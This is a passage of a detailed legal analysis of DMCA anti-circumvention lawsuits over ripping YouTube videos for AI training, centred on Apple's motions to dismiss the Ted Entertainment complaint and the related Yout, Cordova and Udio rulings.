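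Yout also argued that it did what any browser does, running the code that YouTube sends and returning the value that YouTube expects. It relied on *DISH Network v. World Cable* (2012), in which a company had decrypted satellite television signals with genuine subscriber equipment and then rebroadcast the channels. A New York judge had found no circumvention because the equipment worked as its designers intended. Judge Underhill distinguished that case, reasoning that YouTube's designers intended people to stream and that Yout had bypassed the measure by altering the address to reach the file.

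The ruling favors the creators, but parts of it give them only weak support. The judge complained that Yout's description of the technology was vague, and he had to infer which part of it was the rolling cipher. He settled on the "range=" numbers, but such numbers normally tell a server which portion of a file to send, so he probably mistook a routine part of the request for the cipher. He also treated YouTube's measure as neither scrambling nor encryption, while the creators describe the cipher as both. He relied heavily on the lack of a download button, but that does not require a user to apply any "information, or a process or a treatment".

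Yout appealed to the Second Circuit. Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc* reports that at the hearing on February 5, 2024, the judges questioned whether YouTube uses technological measures to protect copyrighted material, and one spoke of the case's "big stakes". More than a year and a half later, the AI music companies Suno and Udio filed *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025), which formally supported neither party. Record companies had accused both firms of ripping songs from YouTube to train their models. According to Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, Suno and Udio told the court that Judge Underhill had missed the difference between access controls and copy controls. They argued that this difference protects fair use, which has to begin with a copy.

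Yout agreed and cited a July 2025 ruling in *Emmerich Newspapers v. Particle Media*, where a news aggregator's software had stripped the paywall code from a newspaper's pages. The judge found no circumvention because the newspaper's server had already sent the full article along with the code. Yout said YouTube likewise sends its videos to anyone who requests them. The comparison works only if YouTube's server would send the data without first receiving the unscrambled value, which the creators in the Apple case deny.

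The Second Circuit had not ruled by June 30, 2026. Complete Music Update (2026) reported in April that the two sides were writing to the court about whether a new Supreme Court decision on contributory infringement mattered. The creators' brief against Apple in late August still cited only the 2022 ruling.

### Robots.txt and what counts as circumvention

Website owners use a robots.txt file to tell automated software which parts of a site to leave alone. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag, IGN and Mashable, accused OpenAI of ignoring those instructions when it collected articles to train its language models. On December 15, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed the publisher's Section 1201(a) claim for good. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* describes the ruling as the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation.

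Judge Stein gave two reasons, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The first is that the instructions are only requests, so they don't control access. The second is that disregarding them isn't circumvention, which requires an affirmative act that "disables or voids" a measure, such as decrypting a work.

The first reason gives Apple little help. Software can ignore a robots.txt file and still receive the page, whereas the creators allege that YouTube's server refuses to deliver a video until it receives the right value. The second could help Apple more, especially on the limits by IP address, because a company that spreads its requests over many addresses has arguably disabled nothing. But judges disagree about this standard. In *Yout*, Judge Underhill had considered almost the same wording, taken from a 2007 Pennsylvania decision, and rejected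 it as too narrow. The statute also lists "avoid" and "bypass", and a person can avoid a measure without disabling it.

### Cordova v. Huneault

The first of the 2026 rulings came from Judge Seeborg's district. Christopher Cordova, who runs the YouTube channel Denver Metro Audits, sued Jonathan Huneault of the Frauditor Troll Channel for using his footage in reaction videos. Cordova alleged that Huneault had obtained the footage with ripping tools that defeated the rolling cipher. Huneault replied that there was no access control because the videos were open to the public, and that nothing showed he had used a ripping tool. Many people who make reaction videos record their screens instead.

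On January 23, 2026, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let the circumvention claim proceed. She held that Cordova had adequately alleged measures "that effectively control access to his videos", as TorrentFreak's *'Ripping' Clips for YouTube Reaction Videos can Violate the DMCA, Court Rules* (2026) quotes her order. In response to the argument that anyone could watch the videos, she wrote, "Whether the videos may be viewed by the public is immaterial". She focused on the measures "intended to prevent unauthorized downloading".

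Her ruling rejects what would become Apple's main argument, but very briefly and in wording that Apple can use. A measure that prevents downloading while letting people watch sounds like a copy control. To treat it as an access control, a judge has to explain why reaching the file is a separate form of access, and in the quoted passages she assumes that it is.

Huneault's point about screen recording bears on the same difficulty. A person who records the screen gets much the same footage without touching the cipher, so the cipher controls access, if at all, only for people who try to get the work in one particular way. That does not defeat the claim under the DVD cases, since someone could also film a television while a DVD was playing, but it makes the cipher look more like a barrier to convenient copying than a control on access.

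### The case against Udio

Udio generates music from text prompts. Sony Music and other record companies alleged that it had used yt-dlp to rip recordings from YouTube for training. Their suit is the earlier case most similar to the one against Apple, although they also sued for copyright infringement.

Udio asked the court to dismiss only the circumvention claim, arguing that the rolling cipher was a copy control. The record companies cited *Corley*, *321 Studios* and *VidAngel* in response. On April 15, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claim, in a six-page order (Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). He held that the complaint plausibly alleged that YouTube's measures "regulate access". But he found that the complaint did not explain how the measures worked in enough detail for him to classify them or decide whether YouTube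 differed from a DVD. He left those questions for a fuller factual record and told Udio it could raise its arguments again.

In his order, the judge noted that the record companies relied on the DVD cases but declined to say whether those cases apply. Loeb & Loeb go further, describing him as rejecting Udio's argument based on them. The order still helped the creators suing Apple, because at this stage they needed only to avoid dismissal. It also suggested a risk in their more detailed complaint, which listed five measures and explained how each one works, giving Apple more to argue about than Udio had.

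### Criticism of the YouTube rulings, and the reply

Critics object that these rulings let platforms restrict access to material they show to everyone. McCarthy (2026) makes this case against *Cordova* in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. McCarthy points out that almost everything on the modern web arrives through some mix of signed addresses, changing tokens, encryption, and limits on bots and the number of requests, all of which are standard engineering. If each of these is an access control, McCarthy argues, ordinary collection of public data becomes circumvention, and a platform can use federal law to enforce its preferences about how people view a page. Goldman added a note that the Udio ruling was "to the same effect".

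McCarthy also complains that Judge DeMarchi did not look for a limit on Section 1201. Federal Circuit judges had worried in *Chamberlain* and *Storage Technology* that the section could create a property right where copyright gives none. DeMarchi could not have adopted their solution, because the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY* binds trial judges in California. McCarthy accepts that the appeals courts are split, but thinks that judges who follow the Ninth Circuit should still ask what stops a plaintiff from turning any "technology speed bump" into an access control.

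The 2022 *Yout* decision drew similar criticism. Techdirt's *There Are All Sorts Of Problems With Ruling That YouTube Ripping Tool* (2022) compared YouTube downloaders to home video recorders, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 because they had substantial lawful uses. Judge Underhill had addressed that comparison in a footnote, explaining that the 1984 case was about infringement, while *Yout* was about circumvention. His answer is legally sound, but it also illustrates the critics' concern that a use copyright law permits can become illegal because of how a website delivers the work.

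The best reply came from the RIAA in the *Yout* appeal. Its *Appellee's Response to Brief of Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs* (2025) distinguishes between access to a performance of a work and access to the work itself. On this view, YouTube gives the public a performance, as a cinema does, but keeps the recording. Someone who gets past the cipher obtains a permanent copy that YouTube never offered the public. The distinction also fits licensing practice, since rights-holders often license streaming and downloads separately and at different prices.

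The difficulty is that copyright law distinguishes a work from a file. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, so the file on YouTube's server is one copy of the video, and anyone streaming it sees and hears the work. Section 1201(a) protects access to "a work", not to a copy. But the Ninth Circuit did not draw that line in *VidAngel*. It compared decrypting a disc to breaking into a locked room to obtain a copy of a film, even though the disc's buyer could already watch the film. The RIAA's distinction is therefore easier to defend as an application of Ninth Circuit precedent than as a reading of the word "work".

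It also leaves McCarthy's practical concern largely unanswered. The robots.txt ruling sets one limit, since a request is not a control. But signed addresses and tokens are more than requests, because a server will refuse software that lacks them. Any large website that uses them could make the same argument as YouTube's creators.

### The position on June 30, 2026

By then, trial courts had repeatedly sided with parties who argued that YouTube's measures could be access controls. Besides *Yout*, *Cordova* and the Sony case against Udio, Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs cite a 2021 South Dakota ruling, *Edland v. Basin Electric*, and a second ruling against Udio, *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, from May 21, 2026. A Virginia court also accepted in 2021 that YouTube puts technical obstacles in front of its files, but it did so in a default judgment.

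None of these courts had heard trial evidence about how the measures work. YouTube had not explained them either. It was not a party to *Yout*, and Van der Sar reported in November 2025 that YouTube had filed no brief in the appeal. Apple faced a series of unfavorable trial-court decisions, but no appeals court had decided whether the rolling cipher or any other YouTube measure is an access control.

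## Apple's motion of July 1, 2026

In its brief of July 1, 2026, Apple asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss the complaint permanently or, failing that, to strike some of the relief the creators wanted. Apple argued that YouTube's measures control copying rather than access, that they do not operate "in the ordinary course", and that ignoring them is not circumvention. It offered no evidence about its training data and took its account of what happened from the complaint.

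The creators say that Apple is liable if it got past any one of YouTube's five measures. To end the case, Apple therefore had to defeat the claim for all five, though it could use different arguments for different measures.

### A painting in a box

Apple's lawyers begin by comparing two ways to keep a painting. The owner might keep it in a black box that nobody can see into without opening, or lend it to a museum that displays it in a glass box. Museum visitors can look at the painting and photograph themselves with it, but they can't photocopy it. In this comparison, the black box is an access control, which Section 1201(a) covers, and the glass box is a copy control, which Section 1201(b) covers. Apple says any member of the public can watch the creators' videos ("No password. No payment. No lock. No key."), so it compares them to the painting in the glass box.

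The comparison explains the statute well but fits YouTube less well. A museum visitor sees the same object that the glass protects, whereas the creators say a YouTube viewer receives a stream and never reaches the file. Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs also dispute that there is no lock or key, calling the rolling cipher a "digital lock" and yt-dlp a "bootleg key". Under the statute, "a process or a treatment" is enough, so no password or payment is required.

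Later in the brief, Apple has to change its box analogy. The box is now glass with some sides painted black, and a visitor can turn it around to see inside. Apple thereby accepts that some routes to the work may be closed. The analogy doesn't settle whether one open side is enough, which is a legal question.

Suppose a person watches one of Matt Fisher's golf lessons in a browser, while a program on a server fetches the file of the same lesson. If the complaint is right, YouTube's player does the unscrambling for the viewer and supplies a valid link and token, while the program has to do the unscrambling itself and supply whatever else YouTube's server requires. Both get the same pictures and sound, but the program ends up with a file it can keep.

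### Copying rather than access

Apple's main argument is that a measure that blocks access only to a YouTube video's file does not control access to a "work" under Section 1201(a). Apple reads "work" as the creative content, not the object that holds it, and argues that the streamed video and its file contain the same work. Since anyone can stream the video, Apple reasons, anyone already has access to the work.

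Apple relies on the complaint for the second step, saying the creators allege that "the videos and the files" together make up the work and "are not distinct from it". But the phrase "the videos and the files" is Apple's. The sentence in the complaint is about the "segmented streams and underlying media representations obtained by Defendant", which is what Apple allegedly took, not what a viewer sees. Apple also cites a paragraph alleging that it obtained the works themselves and not merely separate "files". The creators presumably included that allegation to head off the objection that the statute protects works, not files, but Apple can quote it in support of its own argument.

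Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs conceded less than Apple suggests. They also deny that the public has access to "the underlying audiovisual works themselves", and they define the work as its complete, machine-readable embodiment. But Apple hardly needs the concession, because copyright law separates a work from the copies that contain it, and a judge does not have to accept a legal definition just because it appears in a complaint.

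The last step is less secure. It holds only if an open route to a work means that no measure on another route can control access. *Lexmark* supports that view, but *VidAngel*, which binds Judge Seeborg, weighs against it. Apple responds to *VidAngel* in a footnote, arguing that a measure serving both purposes must first block access, for instance by encrypting the work. The largest gap in the brief is that it does not address the Ninth Circuit's statement that having authorized ways to see the films did not excuse VidAngel.

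Apple addresses *MDY* in another footnote. The Ninth Circuit had split World of Warcraft into several elements and found an access control on only one, the live game. Apple argues that a video and its file are not separate elements, so YouTube's measures have nothing left to protect once the stream is public.

Apple's best support is a remark in *Lexmark*. To illustrate what Section 1201(b) covers, the Sixth Circuit mentioned streaming media, which lets people watch a work "but prevents them from downloading a permanent copy". The creators describe YouTube in much the same way. But *Lexmark* was about printers, so the remark was not part of the court's holding, and it does not bind a California judge. Apple also cites *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), in which a federal court in Los Angeles found that Section 1201(a) does not cover technologies that "permit access to copyrighted work, but restrict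 copying".

The creators' wording also helps Apple. They wrote that YouTube adopted its measures "to impede the downloading of audiovisual content" and that streaming and downloading are "different value propositions".

Apple discusses earlier rulings on YouTube much less. It answers *Cordova* in a footnote, arguing that Section 1201(a) does not cover measures against downloading. Its list of authorities omits *Yout* and both rulings against Udio. In the first Udio ruling, as Loeb & Loeb explain, the judge postponed the choice between access control and copy control until the factual record was fuller. Apple wanted Judge Seeborg to make that choice from the complaint alone.

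In the golf example, the program gains a copy of the lesson but no new access, because anyone could already watch it. This reasoning does not depend on how any of the five measures works, so if it is right, it disposes of all five at once. Neither of Apple's other arguments does that as easily.

### What the Terms of Service say about access

Apple also uses YouTube's terms to distinguish access from use, contending that access is "notably absent" from the list of things the terms prevent. The creators' summary of the terms in the body of their complaint does omit access, mentioning scraping, unauthorized downloading, bulk extraction and data mining. But the first restriction in YouTube's *Terms of Service* itself begins with the word "access", and the creators quote it in a footnote. Another restriction specifically covers accessing the service by automated means.

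YouTube's terms permit people to view content for personal, non-commercial use, so the public has some authority to access the videos. But this conditional permission is narrower than the general right of access that Apple infers from the complaint.

A different part of YouTube's terms would have helped Apple more. It forbids users to circumvent features that "prevent or restrict the copying or other use of Content". This wording resembles the statute's description of a copy control, and it comes from YouTube, which runs the measures. But it is weak evidence, because the same restriction also covers "security-related features", and YouTube was not writing with the categories of Section 1201 in mind.

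Apple's sounder point is that breaking a contract is not the same as circumventing a technical measure. Even if the program in the example violates all of YouTube's terms, the creators must show that it got past an access control.

### The legislative record

Section 1201 does not define "access", so Apple turned to what officials and committees said while Congress was considering the law. The most helpful statement for Apple came from Marybeth Peters of the Copyright Office. On September 16, 1997, she told a House subcommittee that the bill treated measures against infringement separately from measures against access (Peters, 1997, *Statement of Marybeth Peters*). She said measures against infringement "might include a technology that blocks users from downloading copies".

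A 1998 Senate committee report, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in *MDY*, makes the same distinction. According to the report, Section 1201(b) covers a measure that stops people from copying a work but lets them access its "plain text." Apple treats a public stream as equivalent to plain text.

Apple also relies on *House Report 105-551*, a 1998 report by a U.S. House of Representatives committee. The brief quotes the report's explanation that the ban does not cover what a person does after obtaining "authorized access to a copy of a work", even if the person then circumvents further measures. Apple concludes that the creators lost their claim by giving the public access to "at least some form of their works".

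But "a copy" differs from "some form". The creators deny that YouTube gives viewers access to a copy at all. That is debatable, since the viewer's device does receive the video data, but Apple's paraphrase leaves out that question. The House committee also compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room "in order to obtain a copy of a book". Apple quotes this comparison to show that circumvention requires force, but the wording about obtaining a copy favors the creators.

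Peters's testimony is also mixed. Peters told the subcommittee that an owner can publish a work while "controlling the conditions under which others are allowed to see it". Apple quotes this passage, although the passage suggests that publishing a work does not end the owner's control over access. Peters also described the person who may defeat a copy control as someone making fair use of a work "she has lawfully acquired", and a person who streams a video has arguably not acquired it.

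In testimony, Peters left open whether a person who had gained lawful access to a work would then be free to make fair use of it, or whether "each use will require additional authorization". That question is close to the present dispute.

On balance, the record favors Apple. Both Peters and the Senate committee placed measures against copying under Section 1201(b), and Peters used downloading as her example. But she testified more than a year before Congress passed the DMCA, and none of the passages covers a service that streams a work to everyone while withholding the file.

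### "In the ordinary course of its operation"

Apple reads the words "in the ordinary course of its operation" to mean that every user must encounter an access control and do something to overcome it. It compares YouTube's measures to lenses that start out clear and may never darken.

The argument is strongest for two of the "Automation Detectors", the IP limits and CAPTCHAs. A person watching the golf lesson, or a program that fetches only that lesson, probably won't encounter either. The program would have to request many videos first, so whether YouTube blocks the lesson depends on what else the same address has been requesting, which is an odd way to control access to a particular work. Apple cites *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, for the view that the DMCA does not protect technologies that discriminate between categories of users.

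The statute's wording is less favorable to Apple. It refers to the ordinary course of "its" operation, meaning the measure's operation, not the ordinary viewer's. A CAPTCHA operates normally when it stops a suspected bot and requires an answer. Peters excluded technologies that control access "only when used in an unusual way", but screening out bots is the usual way to use a CAPTCHA. The definition does not require a measure to stop everyone, and in *MDY* the Ninth Circuit accepted Warden, which blocked only players using forbidden software. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that CAPTCHAs and bot detection can be access controls even if people can see the same content.

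According to the complaint, session URLs, the third Automation Detector, apply at every playback. Apple replies that when a link expires, the user only has to request a new one, which YouTube will grant. That may show that renewing a link is not circumvention, but not that the measure operates only occasionally.

Apple calls the rolling cipher and proof-of-origin tokens "File Location Maps" and argues that the viewer does nothing because YouTube finds the file for them. This is the weakest part of the argument. Apple cites the DVD cases as examples of genuine access controls, but people who watch DVDs don't apply the decryption keys either. The player does, and the passage Apple quotes from *Reimerdes* refers to keys "required by the software".

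A better distinction is that DVD encryption covers the film itself, not its address. But that distinction is about what the measure protects rather than how often it operates, so Apple would be relying on its first argument again.

### The Copyright Office's 2024 finding

To support its view of the Automation Detectors, Apple said the Copyright Office had already concluded that "analogous" measures do not effectively control access. The Office did make that finding, but it concerned limits on the use of AI services, not CAPTCHAs, expiring links or YouTube.

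The finding appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which recommended exemptions from the circumvention ban. Researchers had asked for permission to test whether generative AI systems were trustworthy. They described several obstacles, including rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send to a service such as ChatGPT in a given period. The Office concluded that a rate limit requires users to refrain from applying information rather than to apply it.

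This reasoning fits YouTube's IP limits well, because an address that stays below the threshold gets the video without supplying anything extra. The reasoning does not fit a CAPTCHA, which requires an answer, or a session URL, which contains details that the server checks. Apple extended the finding to all three by describing them as a single category.

The U.S. Copyright Office also considered two ways around a rate limit. One was to wait longer between requests, which it thought was more like compliance. The other was to rotate IP addresses, as Apple allegedly did. The Office wrote that rotation did not appear to circumvent an effective control, but noted that it had only a "thin record" on the subject. It relied on *Couponcabin v. Savings.com*, a 2016 case in which a website had blocked traffic from certain providers but remained open to visitors using others. The National Telecommunications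 and Information Administration, a federal agency that the Office must consult, also thought rate limits fell outside the ban because they take effect only after a user has lawfully reached the work.

In the same document, the Office called systems that check a user's credentials before granting access "a paradigmatic example" of an access control. Such credentials include an API key, which is a code that software presents to a service. YouTube's proof-of-origin tokens look more like these credentials than like a rate limit, though they authenticate software rather than a person with an account. But the Office also agreed with most trial courts that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention, so it could matter whether Apple's software forged its tokens or obtained valid ones from YouTube.

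The Librarian of Congress decided which exemptions to grant by adopting the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Office's opinion on rate limits was one of its reasons for recommending against an exemption. A judge can give that opinion weight but does not have to follow it.

### Ignoring a measure and avoiding it

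Apple's remaining argument for dismissal is that it circumvented nothing, even if YouTube's measures are access controls. Apple contends that circumvention requires an affirmative act comparable to descrambling or decrypting, and that a person who merely ignores a measure, or never encounters it, has not circumvented it.

Apple bases this reading on two rules for interpreting statutes. The first is that a word takes part of its meaning from the words around it, so "avoid" and "bypass" must describe something like "descramble" and "decrypt". The second is that different wording signals a different meaning. Section 1201(b) defines circumvention separately, with almost the same verbs but without descrambling and decrypting, so Apple infers that the definition in Section 1201(a) is narrower.

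The text only modestly supports this reading. In the U.S. Copyright Office's published version, Section 1201(a) puts "or otherwise" before the whole list of catch-all verbs, which starts with "avoid". This suggests that other methods count too. Section 1201(b) places the word later, in "or otherwise impairing", which makes avoiding and bypassing sound like forms of impairment. The difference could equally mean that Section 1201(a) is broader. Under Apple's reading, "avoid" also adds little, because anyone who disables a measure has already deactivated or impaired it.

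Apple is right that the word must have some limit. If reaching a work by an open route counted as avoiding the measures on every other route, people could break the law by using a route the owner had left open. How much this helps Apple depends on the measure.

The argument that the videos were public helps Apple most with the session URLs. The complaint alleges that Apple's software kept requesting fresh links, and Apple replies that YouTube issued them. A viewer's player also gets new links when it needs them. Unless the software deceived YouTube or forged something, it is hard to see what the software circumvented. Even deception might not count as circumvention. Apple cites *DISH Network v. World Cable*, in which the judge reasoned that lying to persuade someone to open a door does not violate the DMCA.

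The argument is weaker for IP rotation. Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs allege that whenever YouTube blocked one address, the downloading resumed from another. Apple's brief instead states that the Automation Detectors "never triggered", as though the plaintiffs had alleged this. "Avoid" is a natural word for changing addresses after a refusal, which is different from ignoring a measure. Apple answers that YouTube let each new address in: "The gates were down, and Apple strode through." This reverses the metaphor in *hiQ*, a Ninth Circuit decision Apple cites, where a gate that is down is closed. Apple's better defense on this measure is that a rate limit does not control access.

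Apple's argument is weakest on the rolling cipher. Apple states in its brief that the creators "do not allege descrambling", but on the next page it acknowledges their allegation that Apple needed a "descrambling tool". Apple dismisses that allegation as conclusory. However, the complaint names yt-dlp as an example and explains what such a tool does and why the server would refuse a request without it. In the golf example, the program performs this step with code that YouTube did not authorize, which is an affirmative act that closely resembles those the statute lists.

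The first of Apple's two answers is that the tool reveals only the location of a file that is not itself scrambled. This probably takes the tool outside the statute's opening examples, which refer to a scrambled or encrypted "work", but it does not take it outside the catch-all, which refers to avoiding or bypassing a "measure".

Apple also argues that it did not need YouTube to reveal the locations, because the creators say that Panda-70M "functions as a map". This argument conflates two kinds of address. The addresses in the dataset lead to a video's page, but the downloading tool still has to produce a working file URL. If file URLs expire, as the creators allege, a dataset could not store ones that keep working.

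### The request to strike

Apple asked the judge to strike the creators' request for an injunction against copyright infringement if the case continued. Rule 12(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court strike "immaterial" or "impertinent" matter from a complaint. Apple argued that the request qualified because the creators had sued only for circumvention, which the Ninth Circuit treats as a separate wrong from infringement.

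Apple's logic is sound, but its procedure was doubtful. In *Whittlestone v. Handi-Craft* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that courts can't use Rule 12(f) to strike a demand for relief on the ground that the law precludes it. Apple argued that its objection was different because the requested injunction had nothing to do with the creators' claim. That distinction is narrow, and a judge could have refused the injunction at the end of the case instead.

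Apple was somewhat inconsistent about what it wanted removed. At one point it asked the judge to strike any relief related to "scraping" or "downloading", which could include an order against the alleged circumvention. It then described its request as narrow and limited to infringement. It also complained about more than 50 paragraphs that mention copying, downloading or AI training, but did not ask the judge to strike them. Granting the request to strike in full would still have left the creators' claim for statutory damages in place.

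Apple also asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would have prevented the creators from filing a corrected complaint. It argued that they could not amend the complaint to contradict what they had already said about public access. But federal rules generally let plaintiffs amend once without permission soon after a motion to dismiss. The creators amended theirs on July 14, and Apple filed a new motion on July 28.

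### How the press reported the motion

Several accounts reduced the motion to a claim that the videos were public. The headline of Chawake's article gives Apple's defense as "those YouTube videos were public all along". The article adds that the creators had uploaded their videos for free, so in Apple's view "they shouldn't be shocked that Apple looked at them". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tracks reported AI incidents, published a similar one-line version in its AI-generated summary *Apple Sued for Using YouTube Videos to Train AI Models Without Permission* (2026).

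Apple's main argument is that, because the videos were public, the alleged conduct falls outside one provision of the DMCA. The headline version is right about public access, but it wrongly suggests a much broader defense, that a company may take and use whatever is public. Creators keep the copyright in videos they post for free, and Apple took no position on whether training a model on their videos would infringe their rights.

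Apple argued that the DMCA did not ban its access to the videos, which does not necessarily mean that the law authorized it. Apple also cited the license in YouTube's terms that lets users access content. It did not argue that the terms allow scraping, and it repeated the creators' allegation that the terms forbid it. MacRumors described the DMCA claim more broadly, reporting that, according to Apple, both the DMCA and YouTube's terms permitted the access.

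Chawake also correctly observed that Apple "did not deny that it accessed the videos", but Apple did not admit accessing them either. The article described the suit as being about how the AI features in readers' iPhones "got smart", but the complaint is mainly about a video-generation model.

HotHardware's article was more careful than its headline about Apple defending scraping. It explained that Apple was distinguishing access to the videos from their use, and reported Apple's request to strike the infringement-related relief.

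## The amended complaint and the second round of briefs

Judge Seeborg never ruled on Apple's first motion to dismiss. He was due to hear it on August 6, 2026, but the creators filed an amended complaint on July 14. An amended complaint replaces the original, so the motion no longer applied. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entertainment files 1st amended complaint v. Apple to add more allegations* (2026) reported that the creators amended instead of answering the motion, to strengthen their allegations about access controls. Apple moved to dismiss the new complaint on July 28, and the creators filed their opposition on August 24.

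Amending let the creators write allegations to meet arguments they had already seen. It also gave Apple two versions to compare.

### What the creators changed

The creators kept their single claim under Section 1201(a)(1)(A) and the same five measures. Most of their changes correspond to points in Apple's first motion:

| Subject | Original complaint | Amended complaint | Apple's earlier point |
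|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video | "Access to a work" requires a series of authorized processes | "Viewing a work" requires them | Viewers may never encounter the measures |
| Rolling cipher | The server will not deliver the file until software unscrambles a value | This happens "for every playback of every video by every requestor" | The measures do not operate in the ordinary course |
| File URL | Automated software "cannot rely on a static link" | No file is ever "available at a static, unsigned, publicly accessible location" | The file lies in the open at a permanent address |
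| Streaming | YouTube sends segments for temporary playback | The viewer's device discards the segments and never holds a complete work that the viewer can open or copy | A viewer already has access to the work |
| Premium downloads | They play only in YouTube's app, for a limited time | YouTube also encrypts them | The creators do not allege encryption of the videos themselves |
| CAPTCHAs | YouTube "may require" one if traffic looks automated | YouTube "typically" requires one | The measures apply only sometimes |
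| Changing IP addresses | This lets downloading resume after a block | This is "an affirmative technological act" | Ignoring a measure is not circumvention |

The new wording about file URLs helps the creators most. Apple's treasure-map comparison depended on a permanent address that anyone could use. The amended complaint alleges that no such address exists and that every request must carry valid, unexpired, signed parameters. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to take those allegations as true, though evidence might later show otherwise.

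The creators also changed "access" to "viewing" and now allege more plainly that YouTube's measures are steps in every playback, not only barriers around a file that viewers never request.

The addition about Premium downloads may have hurt the creators, because saying that YouTube encrypts those downloads drew attention to the lack of any such allegation about other videos. Apple replied that the case does not involve Premium downloads, and that other videos and files on YouTube need no decryption.

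The creators also rewrote their account of how viewers pay. The April Ted Entertainment complaint had said that people watch YouTube "for free", with advertising. The amended version says they watch "without paying money", and the creators argue that viewers pay with their attention to advertisements. They also argue that scraping brings them no advertising revenue, Premium watch time or view counts. Apple answered that watching an advertisement is not "the application of information" or a process. That is correct, but the creators had not claimed that it was. The allegation mainly explains why a creator who lets everyone watch a video might still care how people reach it.

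The amended complaint kept several sentences that Apple had quoted against the creators, including the one about measures meant "to impede the downloading" of videos. The creators also wrote that YouTube "grants the public one narrow form of access to a given work". They presumably wanted to stress "narrow", but Apple quoted the sentence as a concession that the public has access.

### How Apple changed its motion

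On July 1, Apple (2026) summed up the public's access to the videos as "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." On July 28, it changed this without explanation to "No encryption. No password. No lock, with no key." Apple probably dropped "payment" because the creators now described advertising as a form of payment, and added "encryption" because the creators still could not allege that YouTube encrypted the streamed videos or their files.

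Apple also moved session URLs out of the "Automation Detectors" and grouped them with the rolling cipher and proof-of-origin tokens, calling all three "Playback Connectors". As a result, it now applied the Copyright Office's 2024 finding on rate limits only to IP limits and CAPTCHAs.

Apple's test for an access control became stricter in its second brief. In the first, Apple said Section 1201(a) covers measures that control "access to a work". In the second, it said the section covers measures that control "all access", and that such a measure must be "the only gate", start closed and obstruct every user. YouTube's measures could hardly pass that test if watching a video on its page counts as an open route to the work.

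The test looks too strict, however. Television channels broadcast films that studios also sell on encrypted DVDs. If a "work" is the film itself and not any particular copy, as Apple contends, DVD encryption would stop being an access control once the film appeared on free television, because people could watch it without the disc. That result is hard to reconcile with *VidAngel*.

Apple has some binding support for a milder version of its argument. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit quoted *Lexmark*'s statement that it makes no sense to apply this part of the DMCA to "otherwise-readily-accessible copyrighted works". But the readily accessible works in *MDY* were files on the player's own hard drive, whereas the creators deny that viewers can reach YouTube's files.

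The main addition to Apple's brief is the argument that complying with a measure is not circumvention. Apple had already argued that ignoring one is not. Apple reads the amended complaint as giving two accounts of what its software did. In one, the software went directly to the file URLs and never encountered YouTube's measures. In the other, it encountered them and supplied what they required, such as a valid link or token. Apple compares the second account to opening a door with a genuine key bought secondhand, rather than picking the lock.

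The first account conflicts with the complaint. Apple cites paragraph 59 for its claim that file URLs are "publicly accessible Internet locations". Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs quote the same paragraph as alleging that no file is ever available at such a location. Apple's compliance argument does not depend on whether the URLs are public, because there Apple accepts that the software encountered the measures.

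Apple also tried to hold the creators to their original complaint, citing *Airs Aromatics v. Victoria's Secret*, a 2014 Ninth Circuit decision under which plaintiffs cannot amend a complaint to directly contradict it. Apple argued that the creators had already told the court that the videos and files were the same work. But the passage Apple relies on described what Apple allegedly took, so later distinguishing a stream from a file does not directly contradict that passage.

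### Permission to stream and permission to obtain the file

In their opposition, Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs lead with an argument they made less clearly in April. They say that YouTube's measures protect the stream as well as the file. The server sends nothing until the player satisfies the rolling cipher and presents a valid token, so a person without YouTube's player cannot watch the videos. They argue that, by Apple's own comparison, YouTube keeps the videos in a black box. YouTube gives its player to everyone, but the player still has to unlock the videos, as a licensed DVD player unlocks a disc.

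On this view, Apple would be liable even if its software had played the videos outside YouTube's player without keeping copies. The example helps the creators because it separates access from copying. If the cipher stops unapproved software from playing a video, it controls access to the video as well as preventing downloads.

Under the creators' theory, someone who watches one of Matt Fisher's public golf lessons in an unofficial app that unscrambles the video on its own could violate Section 1201(a), even if the app doesn't save a copy. The creators do not discuss such viewers.

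Apple had objected that the cipher scrambles only the file's address. The creators reply that a lock on a door controls access to what is in the room, even if the contents have no lock of their own. This is a good answer under the statute, which requires a measure to control access to a work but not to encrypt the work itself. The answer would fail if there were a way to reach the videos without getting past the cipher, which is why the new allegation about file URLs is so important.

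The creators also argue that they can win even if streaming counts as free access. They rely on *VidAngel*, where permission to watch a disc did not include permission to decrypt it, and they say YouTube's terms set a similar limit.

Apple had argued that streaming already gives people the whole work, just as someone who reads a book one page at a time, or hears a song over four minutes on the radio, has access to the book or the song. The creators answer that YouTube's segments disappear after playback, so the viewer never possesses the work. Apple is right that a person who watches every segment of a golf lesson has seen the whole lesson. The creators' answer shows only that the viewer has no lasting copy, so it helps them only if "access to a work" can mean access to a copy.

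### A work and its copies

Both sides cite the Copyright Act's definition of copies. Apple says it confirms that a work is different from a copy, so the creators are wrong in law to describe the work as its own "embodiment". The creators argue that one work can exist in many copies, and that its owner can set different conditions for access to each copy.

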